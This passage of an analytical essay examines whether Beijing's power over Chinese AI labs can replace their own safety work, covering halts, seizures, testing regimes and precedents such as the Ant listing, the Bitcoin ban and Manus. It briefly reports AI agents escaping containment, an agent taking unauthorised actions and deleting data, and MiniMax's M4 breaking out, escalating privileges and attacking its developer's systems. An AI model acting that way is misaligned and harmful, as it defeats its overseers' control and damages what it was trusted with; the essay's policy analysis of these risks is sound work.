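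If this mechanism works as described, the first two steps remove outside checks on a lab's tests, and the other two make it harder for staff to act on what they find. So in gaining control over a lab, the state could weaken the safety work it would need to know when to use that control.

### Halting, seizing and redirecting

"State control" covers three different actions, and only one of them reduces risk by itself.

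| Action | What the state does | What happens to the dangerous work | When the risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Orders the lab to end a training run or switch off a model | It stops | As soon as the lab obeys, for as long as the order holds |
| Seizing | Takes over the lab's management, computers or model weights | It continues under new people | If the new managers are more careful than the old ones |
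| Redirecting | Leaves the lab's management in place but gives it a new goal | It continues towards that goal | If the new goal is safer |

A halt works even if the officials who order it know little about AI, because a model that nobody is training or running can't do much new harm. But a halt doesn't reach copies that are already public, and another lab may carry on with similar work. Seizing a lab only changes who controls the model. The same dangerous model is still on the same servers, and some of the people who understood it best may have left. Redirecting a lab can lower or raise the risk. A lab that the state moves from chatbots to testing models for dangerous capabilities becomes safer, while one that it moves to cyber operations probably becomes more dangerous. If a government seizes a lab to shut it down, the reduction in risk comes from the shutdown.

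A government can seize control of frontier AI development without formally owning the labs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the American government could monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban such training outside its own project. In China, The Cairo Review expects a milder approach it calls state steering, in which the government directs private firms through permits, computing power, procurement and informal instruction. Beijing has good reason to go no further, because the labs depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and room to experiment, and they could lose all three in a takeover.

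The essay names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

- a lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance;
- a major safety or political incident occurs;
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan;
- American labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's;
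- the state loses control over computing power, for instance because labs train their models abroad.

Only the second condition is about safety, and a leak of politically sensitive information would also meet it. In the other four cases, Beijing would want a lab to be more obedient or more useful, so it would tend to redirect or seize the lab. If this list is roughly right, Beijing would want the work to continue in most of the situations where it would tighten control over a lab.

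The Cairo Review also warns that Beijing could add so many controls that they drive away talent and discourage experiments. This would hurt the economy, but its effect on catastrophic risk is mixed. A slower lab would take longer to build a dangerous model, but the staff who leave may include the people best able to test it, and leaders who see China falling behind may respond with more pressure. The government also wouldn't need excessive controls to slow a lab down, since it could order the lab to do so.

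### How Washington and Beijing read each other's controls

State control in one country can also raise the risk in the other. The biggest danger, according to the Cairo Review, is that each government will read the other's controls as militarization. Some Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon dispute and reports that Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency (the American signals-intelligence service) as proof that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments constrain it. American analysts often take Chinese state steering to mean that Beijing has effectively nationalized its labs.

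The American reading is easy to find in print. In the House Select Committee on China's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026), on the aerospace industry, committee chair John Moolenaar said that "there are no private companies in China" because of the country's policy of military-civil fusion. On the Chinese side, an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, suggests that warnings about AI fail to produce cooperation because countries now compete over how to define the risk.

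After an accident, Beijing might send security officials into a lab, which would then stop publishing. From the outside, this would look the same as the start of a secret weapons programme. Washington could misread it and give its own labs more computing power and shorter deadlines, which could lead Beijing to hurry in turn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns more generally that other states may respond to a national AI project by racing, at the expense of security or safety. So even a takeover carried out purely for safety might increase the total risk.

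A halt can cause similar suspicion, because if Beijing blocks the release of a strong model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the lab has stopped working on it or is continuing in secret. In a joint report with the Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could limit misuse, but the committees present it as part of a commercial strategy in which foreign users first become dependent and later suffer for it.

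### Whether Chinese labs already work with the military

How wrong the American reading is depends partly on what Chinese labs do for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Cairo Review claims that there is "no evidence" that they have been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex. There is plenty of evidence that the PLA wants their models:

- Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, while one referred to Alibaba's Qwen.
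- The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents within six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek.
- IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the House committees' joint report, describes a notice from July 2026 for a cyber training facility. The military wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" there.

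None of this requires the labs to take part, because their models are open-weight. In the cases the Jamestown Foundation describes, defence companies won the contracts. The wider market looks similar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 15 organisations that won the most, 11 were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutes. Using the same data, Remler finds that 70% of the winners were from outside the traditional defence sector, but these vendors need not be frontier developers.

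The best evidence against the claim concerns Z.ai, which American officials call Zhipu. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that the company and the unit have a line of contact, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Z.ai also earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises, according to Remler. Both committee chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, which is a reason for some caution about their interpretation of the visits.

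"No evidence" was therefore too strong, at least by November 2026, although deep involvement remains unproven. Most Chinese labs probably do not yet work under the secrecy and deadlines of securitized development, since they were still publishing the weights of strong models that autumn. Military use already creates a smaller problem. In May 2026 the PLA asked for a system in which models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax would run on an internal network without internet access, beyond the developers' control.

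### Discipline and secrecy as possible benefits

The case against state control leaves out two things that a state project might do better than a company. The first is enforcing discipline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns about races, but says that a national project may be the most secure option because it can impose strict personnel, physical and cybersecurity standards. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) credits governments with strong experience in building controllable and secure systems. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes specific rules, such as having a board set red lines for how far AI systems may speed up AI research, with oversight that increases as the research accelerates. All three mainly discuss what a government could do, and the last two were written with the United States in mind.

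Even an excellent Chinese safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power would be only weak evidence about AI. Governments everywhere regulate both fields closely, and a single accident in either can do great damage, but their regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations, many of them from other countries, and know fairly well what a safe design looks like. The House Select Committee on China found that China's aerospace firms also received technology and expertise from Western companies. Frontier AI has no comparable body of experience on which to base rules, and a secret project would have trouble getting such knowledge from abroad. Strict discipline would probably help most with preventing theft, because the precautions are well understood, and least with preventing loss of control.

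The second possible benefit is that secrecy keeps dangerous models from spreading. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. This put it at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If the state had taken over Z.ai and kept the weights secret, far fewer people would have had access to these abilities.

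Whether secrecy reduces a lab's total catastrophic risk depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose half comes from outsiders who misuse the lab's models and half from accidents and loss of control inside the lab. A takeover that removes 80% of the outside risk reduces the total as long as the inside risk rises by less than 80%. If haste and the loss of outside testing double the inside risk, the total rises by 10%. For an open-weight lab whose models are mainly good at cyberattacks, the outside share is probably much larger than half, so secrecy looks attractive. For a lab that uses its best model to build the next one, the inside share may be larger.

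A government could also get much of this benefit without taking over the lab. It could ban public downloads of the most dangerous models and leave the lab open to outside testers, which would avoid most of the drawbacks of treating AI development as a national security matter.

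## The case that the state needs company safety work in order to intervene

Officials can't ban downloads of the most dangerous models unless they know which models those are. People who hold a middle position accept that Beijing has real power over the labs, but think this power depends on information and tools that only the developers produce. On this view, state power and company safety work are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable.

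*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that the state needs company safety work in order to intervene. Four of its six authors work at Chinese universities, and it first appeared in November 2025. The paper argues that Chinese regulators should make frontier safety policies compulsory. Although it doesn't set out to refute the substitution claim, its reasons also suggest that the ministries could do little without these policies.

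### Four phases of an emergency

The argument starts from Beijing's own statements about AI risk. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Two months earlier, a new National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues infer that the leaders are seriously considering catastrophes, by which they mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This inference may be a little hasty, because the plan also lists network data security incidents, most of which kill nobody.

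The Emergency Response Law splits the handling of any disaster into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. TC260's 2025 emergency guide applied the same phases to generative AI.

The early phases, though, include few measures against catastrophic risk. The current standard for the release gate, which TC260 issued in April 2025, requires providers to check their models for 31 risks, such as forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable service. Emergency preparedness, meaning the measures that would reduce catastrophic risk while a developer is still building a model, is "underdeveloped" according to Zhang and colleagues. They think frontier safety policies could fill much of this gap.

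| Phase | What a frontier safety policy contributes | What else the phase needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds, with precautions planned for each | Shared benchmarks, warnings between developers, a reporting channel to government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Repeated tests for dangerous capabilities | Monitoring of user requests, and cloud providers that watch for models copying themselves |
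| Response and rescue | Precautions that are ready to use | Incident reports, power to cut off access or hardware, outside experts |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Records of what the model could do and when | Investigations that don't assign blame, regular drills |

The policies contribute most in the first two phases, and the paper states that response and recovery need more. The state has roughly the opposite strengths, since its clearest emergency powers apply once harm has begun and it has few rules that would give it advance warning of harm from an AI model.

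Incident reporting matters both before and during a crisis, because the company and the government have to set up the channel before the company needs it. Some foreign rules also set deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Beijing might find that principle hard to adopt, at least if it relies on managers' fear of prison to make labs behave well. That fear would also give managers a strong reason not to report incidents.

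Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to the earthquake monitoring that gives China early warning of a tremor. The comparison is helpful, but it matters for the substitution claim that the state can put a seismometer wherever it likes and read it without help, while an unreleased model sits on a company's servers and most of the people who know how to test it work for the company. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about developers everywhere, noting that reducing the risks takes up-to-date information about frontier systems, much of which is held by the organisations that build them.

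### A test finds that a model helps with a biological attack

Suppose a Chinese developer has nearly finished a new model and wants to know whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. The staff start with a cheap set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge, and the model does well. They then run a human uplift study, which measures how much the model adds to the tools people already have. One group of volunteers works through harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack using only the internet, and another group can also use the model. The first group gets 10% of the steps right and the second gets 45%. The uplift is 35 percentage points, and the company's policy set the threshold at 20. (All these numbers are invented.)

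What happens next depends on who learns of the result:

1. The test staff tell their managers, who already have a plan. They keep the weights private, filter questions about dangerous biology and tighten security against theft. They need no official's permission for any of this. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.
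2. The company informs the government. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both promised to notify authorities about models that reach certain levels. Chinese rules require companies to report incidents, but it is doubtful that a bad test result counts as one, so this step may depend on the company's goodwill.
3. The CAC can refuse to clear the model for public use, or clear only a filtered version. It can also ask the other developers whether their models are as capable.
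4. The State Council can warn health and security agencies. It could probably also forbid the company to publish the weights, using its general duty to take preventive measures.

Now suppose nobody ran the test, so the managers have no reason to hold the model back. Either the CAC checks the filing against the 31 listed risks, finds nothing wrong and clears the service, or the company uploads the weights. Nobody has lied or disobeyed an order. The officials have the same powers as in the first case, but no reason to use them. If someone then uses the model to start an epidemic, a doctor will probably be the first to notice. The government can close cities and requisition hospitals, but it may not find out for a long time that an AI model was involved, and meanwhile other people can keep using it.

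A formula shows which parts of company safety work the state could replace here. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects the danger before release, *c* the chance that the company then stops on its own, and *s* the chance that the state stops it. If the company and the state decide independently, the chance of averting the disaster is

*d* × [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)].

With a half-hearted company (*c* = 0.5), a very effective state (*s* = 0.9) and *d* = 0.6, the company alone averts 30% of such disasters, the state alone 54%, and the two together 57%. The substitution claim is therefore right that a strong state makes the company's own willingness to stop nearly redundant. But if *d* is only 0.1, the three figures fall to 5%, 9% and 9.5%, and even a state that never failed to act would avert only 10%. The formula also favors the state, because it assumes that whoever detects the danger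 tells the government.

### What officials notice without the developers

Chinese regulators often act without waiting for a developer to report anything. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the law professor Zhang Linghan (2026) describes China's approach as "rapid, targeted regulatory responses to concrete problems". Regulators stepped in when particular uses of AI began to cause tangible social concerns. Zhang presents this as a strength because it lets the rules keep pace with the technology.

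The approach worked fairly well in the OpenClaw episode, which Zhang and colleagues recount. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese tech companies and local governments in early 2026. In February a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology carried a warning that the agent might take unauthorised actions. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand its users and delete their emails and important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. These warnings and restrictions did not require the developer to have a frontier safety policy.

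This is evidence against a strict version of the middle position, on which the state can't see problems without company safety work. But OpenClaw was already in wide use, and its harms, such as deleted emails, were noticeable and not fatal, so regulators could wait and learn from experience. They can't do that with a model whose first visible failure is an epidemic, or with one that only a lab's own staff have used. In 2024, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, worried that China's push to develop AI might keep top policymakers from seeing the full harm until it was too late to reverse, according to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*.

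The state could get earlier warnings by relying more on researchers' ethics. China has begun piloting AI ethics review, which is meant to define which research and commercial uses the government encourages and which it forbids. The World Internet Conference (2026) says this will help with risks including privacy breaches, financial security and unclear accountability for algorithms. These risks are reasonable to review, but a committee that concentrated on them could easily approve a model without asking whether it helps with a biological attack. Even if the committee did ask, it would need someone to have tested the model for that risk.

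### Voluntary policies written by interested parties

One objection to the middle position is that company safety policies may not be worth much. They are mostly voluntary, and the companies that write them make money from releasing models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. DeepSeek's new policy disappeared from its website within a day. Zhang and colleagues report METR's count that eight of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so by the end of 2025. They also cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that pausing is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially.

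Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an American legal research institute, drew a similar lesson from recent cases in which AI agents escaped containment. Arnold said voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

Zhang and colleagues would answer that this is a reason to make the policies compulsory. The release gate already requires documents (on training data, labelling and plans for monitoring) and a security assessment, and the authors would add something to each:

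- The documents would include a frontier safety policy. It would have to name several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities and the precautions that each would trigger, so that the company plans for a danger before it arrives.
- The assessment would include tests for catastrophic risk. Regulators could, for example, require the set of tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed, and have companies report the results.

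Chinese regulators are already familiar with the idea. A February 2024 draft of the same standard told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. One proposal is for TC260 to turn this into a proper standard. Regulators who can already enforce a standard covering 31 risks could presumably enforce one that covers a few more.

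This reply deals well with the problem that the policies are voluntary, but less well with the conflict of interest. A company that has to run a biological test can still run it badly, for instance by asking each question once and recording a refusal as proof of safety. Regulators could set the tests and thresholds themselves, but developers would then learn to pass those particular tests, and the tests would become outdated as the technology advanced. The paper acknowledges that government-led systems can become rigid, that companies left to themselves may underreport, and that safety policies may do little against threats nobody foresaw. Outside reviewers who check a company's compliance would help, although they too would depend on the company for access.

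### Whether the state could do the testing

Someone who believes in substitution could accept all this and reply that the state should demand the tests or run them itself, which are different proposals. If officials order a company to test its models, the company's staff still do the work, so the order produces company safety work rather than replacing it. This may well be the best use of state power, but it is no reason to worry less about labs whose safety teams are small now.

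If officials run the tests themselves, the state would replace at least one part of company safety work. State-backed institutes already test some models. In testing for biological weapons risks, a government might do better than a company because it can use secret knowledge that no company ought to have. Open weights would make testing easier. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them, as The Straits Times notes. A ministry's testers could do the same, but everyone else could download the model too.

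To find the danger before release, official testers would need the developer to provide the model, preferably in a version without safeguards, and engineers who know how to bring out its full abilities. They would need both several times during training, since a lab may use a model internally long before it files anything with the CAC. Beijing could order a company to provide all of this, but officials would still have to keep up with models that change every few months. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and two colleagues have argued that bureaucratic regulators have inherent limits in responding to fast technological change.

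Even a ministry that ran excellent tests would need the company to do most of the work that follows. It could order the developer to filter dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and protect the weights from theft, but the developer's engineers would have to build these systems, which takes time. If they hadn't started before the test results arrived, the ministry could either let the model run without protection or shut it down.

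## How quickly and completely Beijing can stop an AI developer

Shutting down a model is the only safety measure a ministry could order without waiting for the developer's engineers to build anything. The party-state has stopped enough technology businesses since 2020 to give some idea of how fast it acts and how much it misses. Most of these cases involve share sales, takeovers and products, but a crisis inside a lab would require switching off computers that are already running. The only large precedent is the ban on Bitcoin mining.

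### Ant Group's share listing

In autumn 2020 Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, was about to raise around $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong was due to start on November 5. On October 24 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a public speech. Four regulators, including the central bank, summoned Ma and two executives on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing.

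The suspension of Ant's share listing came ten days after Jack Ma's speech and took effect at once. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision personally, which would help explain why several bodies moved together so fast. But people kept paying and borrowing through Alipay, and regulators took until July 2023 to finish restructuring the company and fine it about $1 billion.

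A share listing is also about the easiest thing for a government to stop. The listing had not happened yet, it needed an exchange's consent, and officials had nothing to find or switch off. An AI model awaiting approval for release is in much the same position, but a training run already under way is harder to stop because the developer needs no further permission to continue it.

### The ban on Bitcoin mining

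Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger and earn coins for doing so. A ban on mining is therefore an order to switch off computers, which makes it the closest precedent for halting AI development. Beijing took a while to decide on one. In April 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) put mining on a draft list of industries to phase out, then left it off the final version. The ban came in 2021:

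- On May 21 a financial committee of the State Council, chaired by vice-premier Liu He, called for a crackdown on mining.
- In June the provinces acted. On June 18 Sichuan told power companies to close 26 suspected mines within two days.
- On September 24 the NDRC and other national authorities banned new mining projects and told local governments to phase out the remaining ones.

Cambridge University's Centre for Alternative Finance estimates how the world's mining power divides between countries. Its figures for China are:

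| Month | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The figure of zero is almost certainly too low. The centre locates miners by their internet addresses, which it gets from mining pools (groups of miners that share their earnings). Miners can disguise an address by routing their traffic through another country. The centre took the sudden jump in September as a sign that some miners had kept working in secret over the summer and then become less careful about hiding. According to the centre, they used electricity from outside the grid and spread their machines over many small sites.

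Most of the Bitcoin mining machines in China probably did stop at first. The network's total computing power, which can be estimated from how quickly new entries appear, fell by about half between mid-May and early July 2021, and China had contributed roughly that much. So Beijing needed about six weeks to close most of a large industry, but by September China's share was back to half its May level.

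That is a fair success if the aim is to save electricity or limit financial speculation, because each closed mine helps, but it would be a failure against an AI system that can do great damage from a single surviving copy.

### Why a large AI data centre is easier to find

Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. An advanced AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The site needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The chips alone would cost more than $1 billion, which few companies in China can afford.

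The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so developers usually keep them close together. A cryptocurrency mining machine works on its own and needs to send and receive very little data, so its owner can move it by truck and plug it in next to a small dam.

Running a finished model takes much less hardware and power than training one. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Two or three servers with eight advanced chips each can hold it, and they draw perhaps 20 to 30 kilowatts, about as much as eight cryptocurrency mining machines. Beijing could therefore fairly easily find the site where a developer trains its next model, but a stolen copy running in a back room would be about as hard to find as a small covert cryptocurrency mine.

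Large sites can also stay hidden if local officials help. Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a cryptocurrency-mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had officials falsify statistics to hide the mining. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. Local governments that have courted an AI company for its jobs and taxes might have similar reasons to protect it, although a famous lab would be hard to disguise.

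### Manus and the travel curbs

The first AI case of 2026 is Manus, a startup whose AI agent does tasks such as coding and market research. It started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for a reported $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026). Zhou thinks this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

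The order reached a long way. As Chambers, a legal publisher, points out, the buyer was an American company and the seller that appeared in public was a Singaporean one. But the order worked slowly:

- By June 11 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase it out, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy it back, as Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported.
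- On August 11, 15 weeks after the order, Manus told its users that it would become independent again.
- Manus planned to delete some users' data on August 23 and 24, which would lock them out for about two days, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

The only interruption China Daily mentions is that some users lost access for two days. The order changed the agent's ownership, but the agent kept working for millions of people. Undoing a completed merger is much slower than blocking a future listing, because the parties have to separate data, staff and money. Stopping a training run should be closer in speed to the Ant case, since the developer's engineers can end the computation with a few commands.

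Beijing also barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while officials investigated the deal, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Bloomberg reported on May 26 that government agencies had begun to require some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had only had to report their travel plans.

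Beijing widened the curbs in September. New border rules, announced about six weeks earlier, took effect on September 15. They let officials stop people from leaving the country if those people have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Later that month, agencies extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites another Bloomberg story.

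The travel curbs would have some use in a crisis, because the engineers who understand a dangerous model would be in China, where the emergency law lets officials require their help. But the curbs do not stop the engineers' work, and the officials who imposed them want that work to stay in China and go well. The curbs may not even keep the engineers there. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma of Carnegie China as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

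### From access talks to export controls

In June and early July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. NDRC officials also attended. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the officials discussed limiting both closed and more open models and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. They had not decided the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed stricter limits that would bar developers from releasing the most sensitive frontier models publicly or allow them to offer those models only within China.

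The proposal that appeared on October 16 was milder. The commerce ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) describes the main categories:

- Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or agents designed for settings such as national defence.
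- They might need permission to export models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

The list also includes AI that writes malicious code or helps find software vulnerabilities, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry said one of its aims was "ensuring that AI remains under human control". Of the actions in this record, these proposed export controls come closest to a safety measure against dangerous models.

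However, the controls would have large exceptions. They would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also leave out technology that is already public, and open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences. If developers get such licences for the weights of their strongest models, the state will rarely use its power to block the release of weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

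One part of the system started immediately, requiring companies from October 16 to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including exports already under way. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval. The Chinese wording in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says only that the companies had gone through the registration formalities and completed their open-source release and overseas licensing.

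An approval would suggest that officials examined the models and might have said no. If the companies only had to register, the episode is evidence only that two leading developers complied within six days with a requirement attached to a draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that the models were already available abroad, so their foreign users probably noticed nothing.

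### Products and investigations

The CAC came closer to stopping a working AI system with its rules on humanlike AI services, which cover products that imitate people to build lasting emotional interaction with users. It introduced the rules in April, and they took effect on July 15. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that Doubao and Qwen would switch off their custom agents by that date, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June (China Money Network, *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns*, 2026).

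The companies may have needed little pressure. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer who suggested that they were also cutting investment in products that made little money. In any case, they removed a feature and kept the underlying models.

The CAC can also act without new rules. On September 10 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude to collect its answers. According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), by September 22 the CAC had summoned all seven and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty. Anthropic attributed about 151 million of some 190 million exchanges to Alibaba, but The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*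 reported that the regulator concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because they had allegedly sent sensitive user data to Claude. Officials can evidently get seven developers to answer questions about leaked data within two weeks.

### No known halt to a training run

Put side by side, the cases have a clear pattern.

| Case | Who acted | From decision to effect | What stopped | What carried on |
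|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, November 2020 | Financial regulators and the Shanghai exchange | Immediate | The share sale | Payments and lending |
| Bitcoin mining, May 2021 | A State Council committee, then the provinces and the NDRC | About six weeks for most machines | Most mining, at first | Covert mining |
| Manus, April 2026 | The NDRC | 15 weeks until Manus announced the separation | Meta's ownership | The AI agent |
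| Travel curbs, by May 2026 | Unnamed government agencies | Unknown | Trips abroad without approval | Work at the labs |
| Humanlike agents, April 2026 | The CAC | About three months, as the rules provided | Custom agents in some apps | The models behind them |
| Export controls, October 2026 | The commerce and science ministries | Registration at once, the rest after consultation | Unregistered transfers of listed technology | Training, use within China and online access from abroad |

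Apart from the mining ban, these acts affected money, people, services and exports. None of them stopped a developer from building or using a model internally. There seems to be no public report of the Chinese state halting a training run or switching off an unreleased model for safety reasons.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that officials have never ordered a halt. An official could give such an order by telephone, and the staff who received it would have good reasons to keep quiet. Even the travel curbs became known only through anonymous sources. Perhaps, too, no Chinese model had seemed dangerous enough for anyone to want a halt, at least until 2026.

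At least one later model might have qualified. During training and testing, MiniMax's M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters, was able to break out of its closed environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax strengthened its internal defences, restricted some capabilities in the public version and offered them separately to a small group of domestic research institutions. The article, published in the party-run newspaper Global Times, presents these as the company's own steps, though officials may have been involved behind the scenes. If they weren't, a company's safety work dealt with the kind of danger inside a lab that state power is supposed to cover.

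If Beijing ordered a well-known developer to stop a training run, the run would probably stop within about a day. Officials know who the managers are and where they live, and the managers have a great deal to lose and good reason, from previous cases, to expect punishment if they refuse. This is a guess, but it fits how quickly the Ant suspension and the October registrations happened.

Checking that the run has stopped would be harder. Officials can cut the power to a data centre, but the same site may also run chatbots and business software that millions of people use. To stop only the dangerous work, they need to know which chips are doing it. From outside, a cluster training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to read and understand the developer's records or trust what its engineers told them. A company that wanted to continue might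 move a smaller version of the run to another site. The most famous labs would probably not dare to do this, but some Bitcoin miners kept operating in secret after China banned mining.

### Computers and copies abroad

Beijing controls electricity and buildings only within China, and some Chinese companies train their models abroad. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so developers rent them in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek still trained in China. It is unclear how much of Chinese companies' training now happens abroad.

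The October draft would make this easier to continue. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas could qualify for simpler licensing, as could joint research that uses foreign resources. This makes sense if the government wants its companies to have enough chips, but more of the machines Beijing might one day want to switch off would then be in other countries.

If ByteDance were training a model in Malaysia and Chinese officials decided it was too dangerous, they could call ByteDance's managers in Beijing, who could end the run remotely. This should be nearly as fast as stopping a run in China, as long as the managers obey and the system still responds to commands. If the system had locked out its operators, someone would have to go to the data centre and turn off the power. In China, officials could order this under the emergency law. In Malaysia, they would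 have to persuade the data centre's owner or the Malaysian government, and explain a danger they might prefer to keep secret. Beijing and Washington set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it would not directly help if the machines were in a third country.

Companies can also try to leave China. Manus had moved its headquarters abroad and laid off its staff in China before Meta bought it, and the NDRC still undid the sale. But two of its founders were within reach of the Chinese authorities, and Beijing would have had less leverage if the whole team had been abroad. The travel curbs look like an attempt to stop whole teams from leaving. The Straits Times reports that Beijing was also investigating whether other AI startups that had moved abroad had broken export rules.

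Copies that foreigners have already downloaded are even harder to recall. Beijing could make Alibaba erase a Qwen model from its own data centre in Singapore, but not from a university's servers in Brazil.

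## Whether officials would learn of the danger in time

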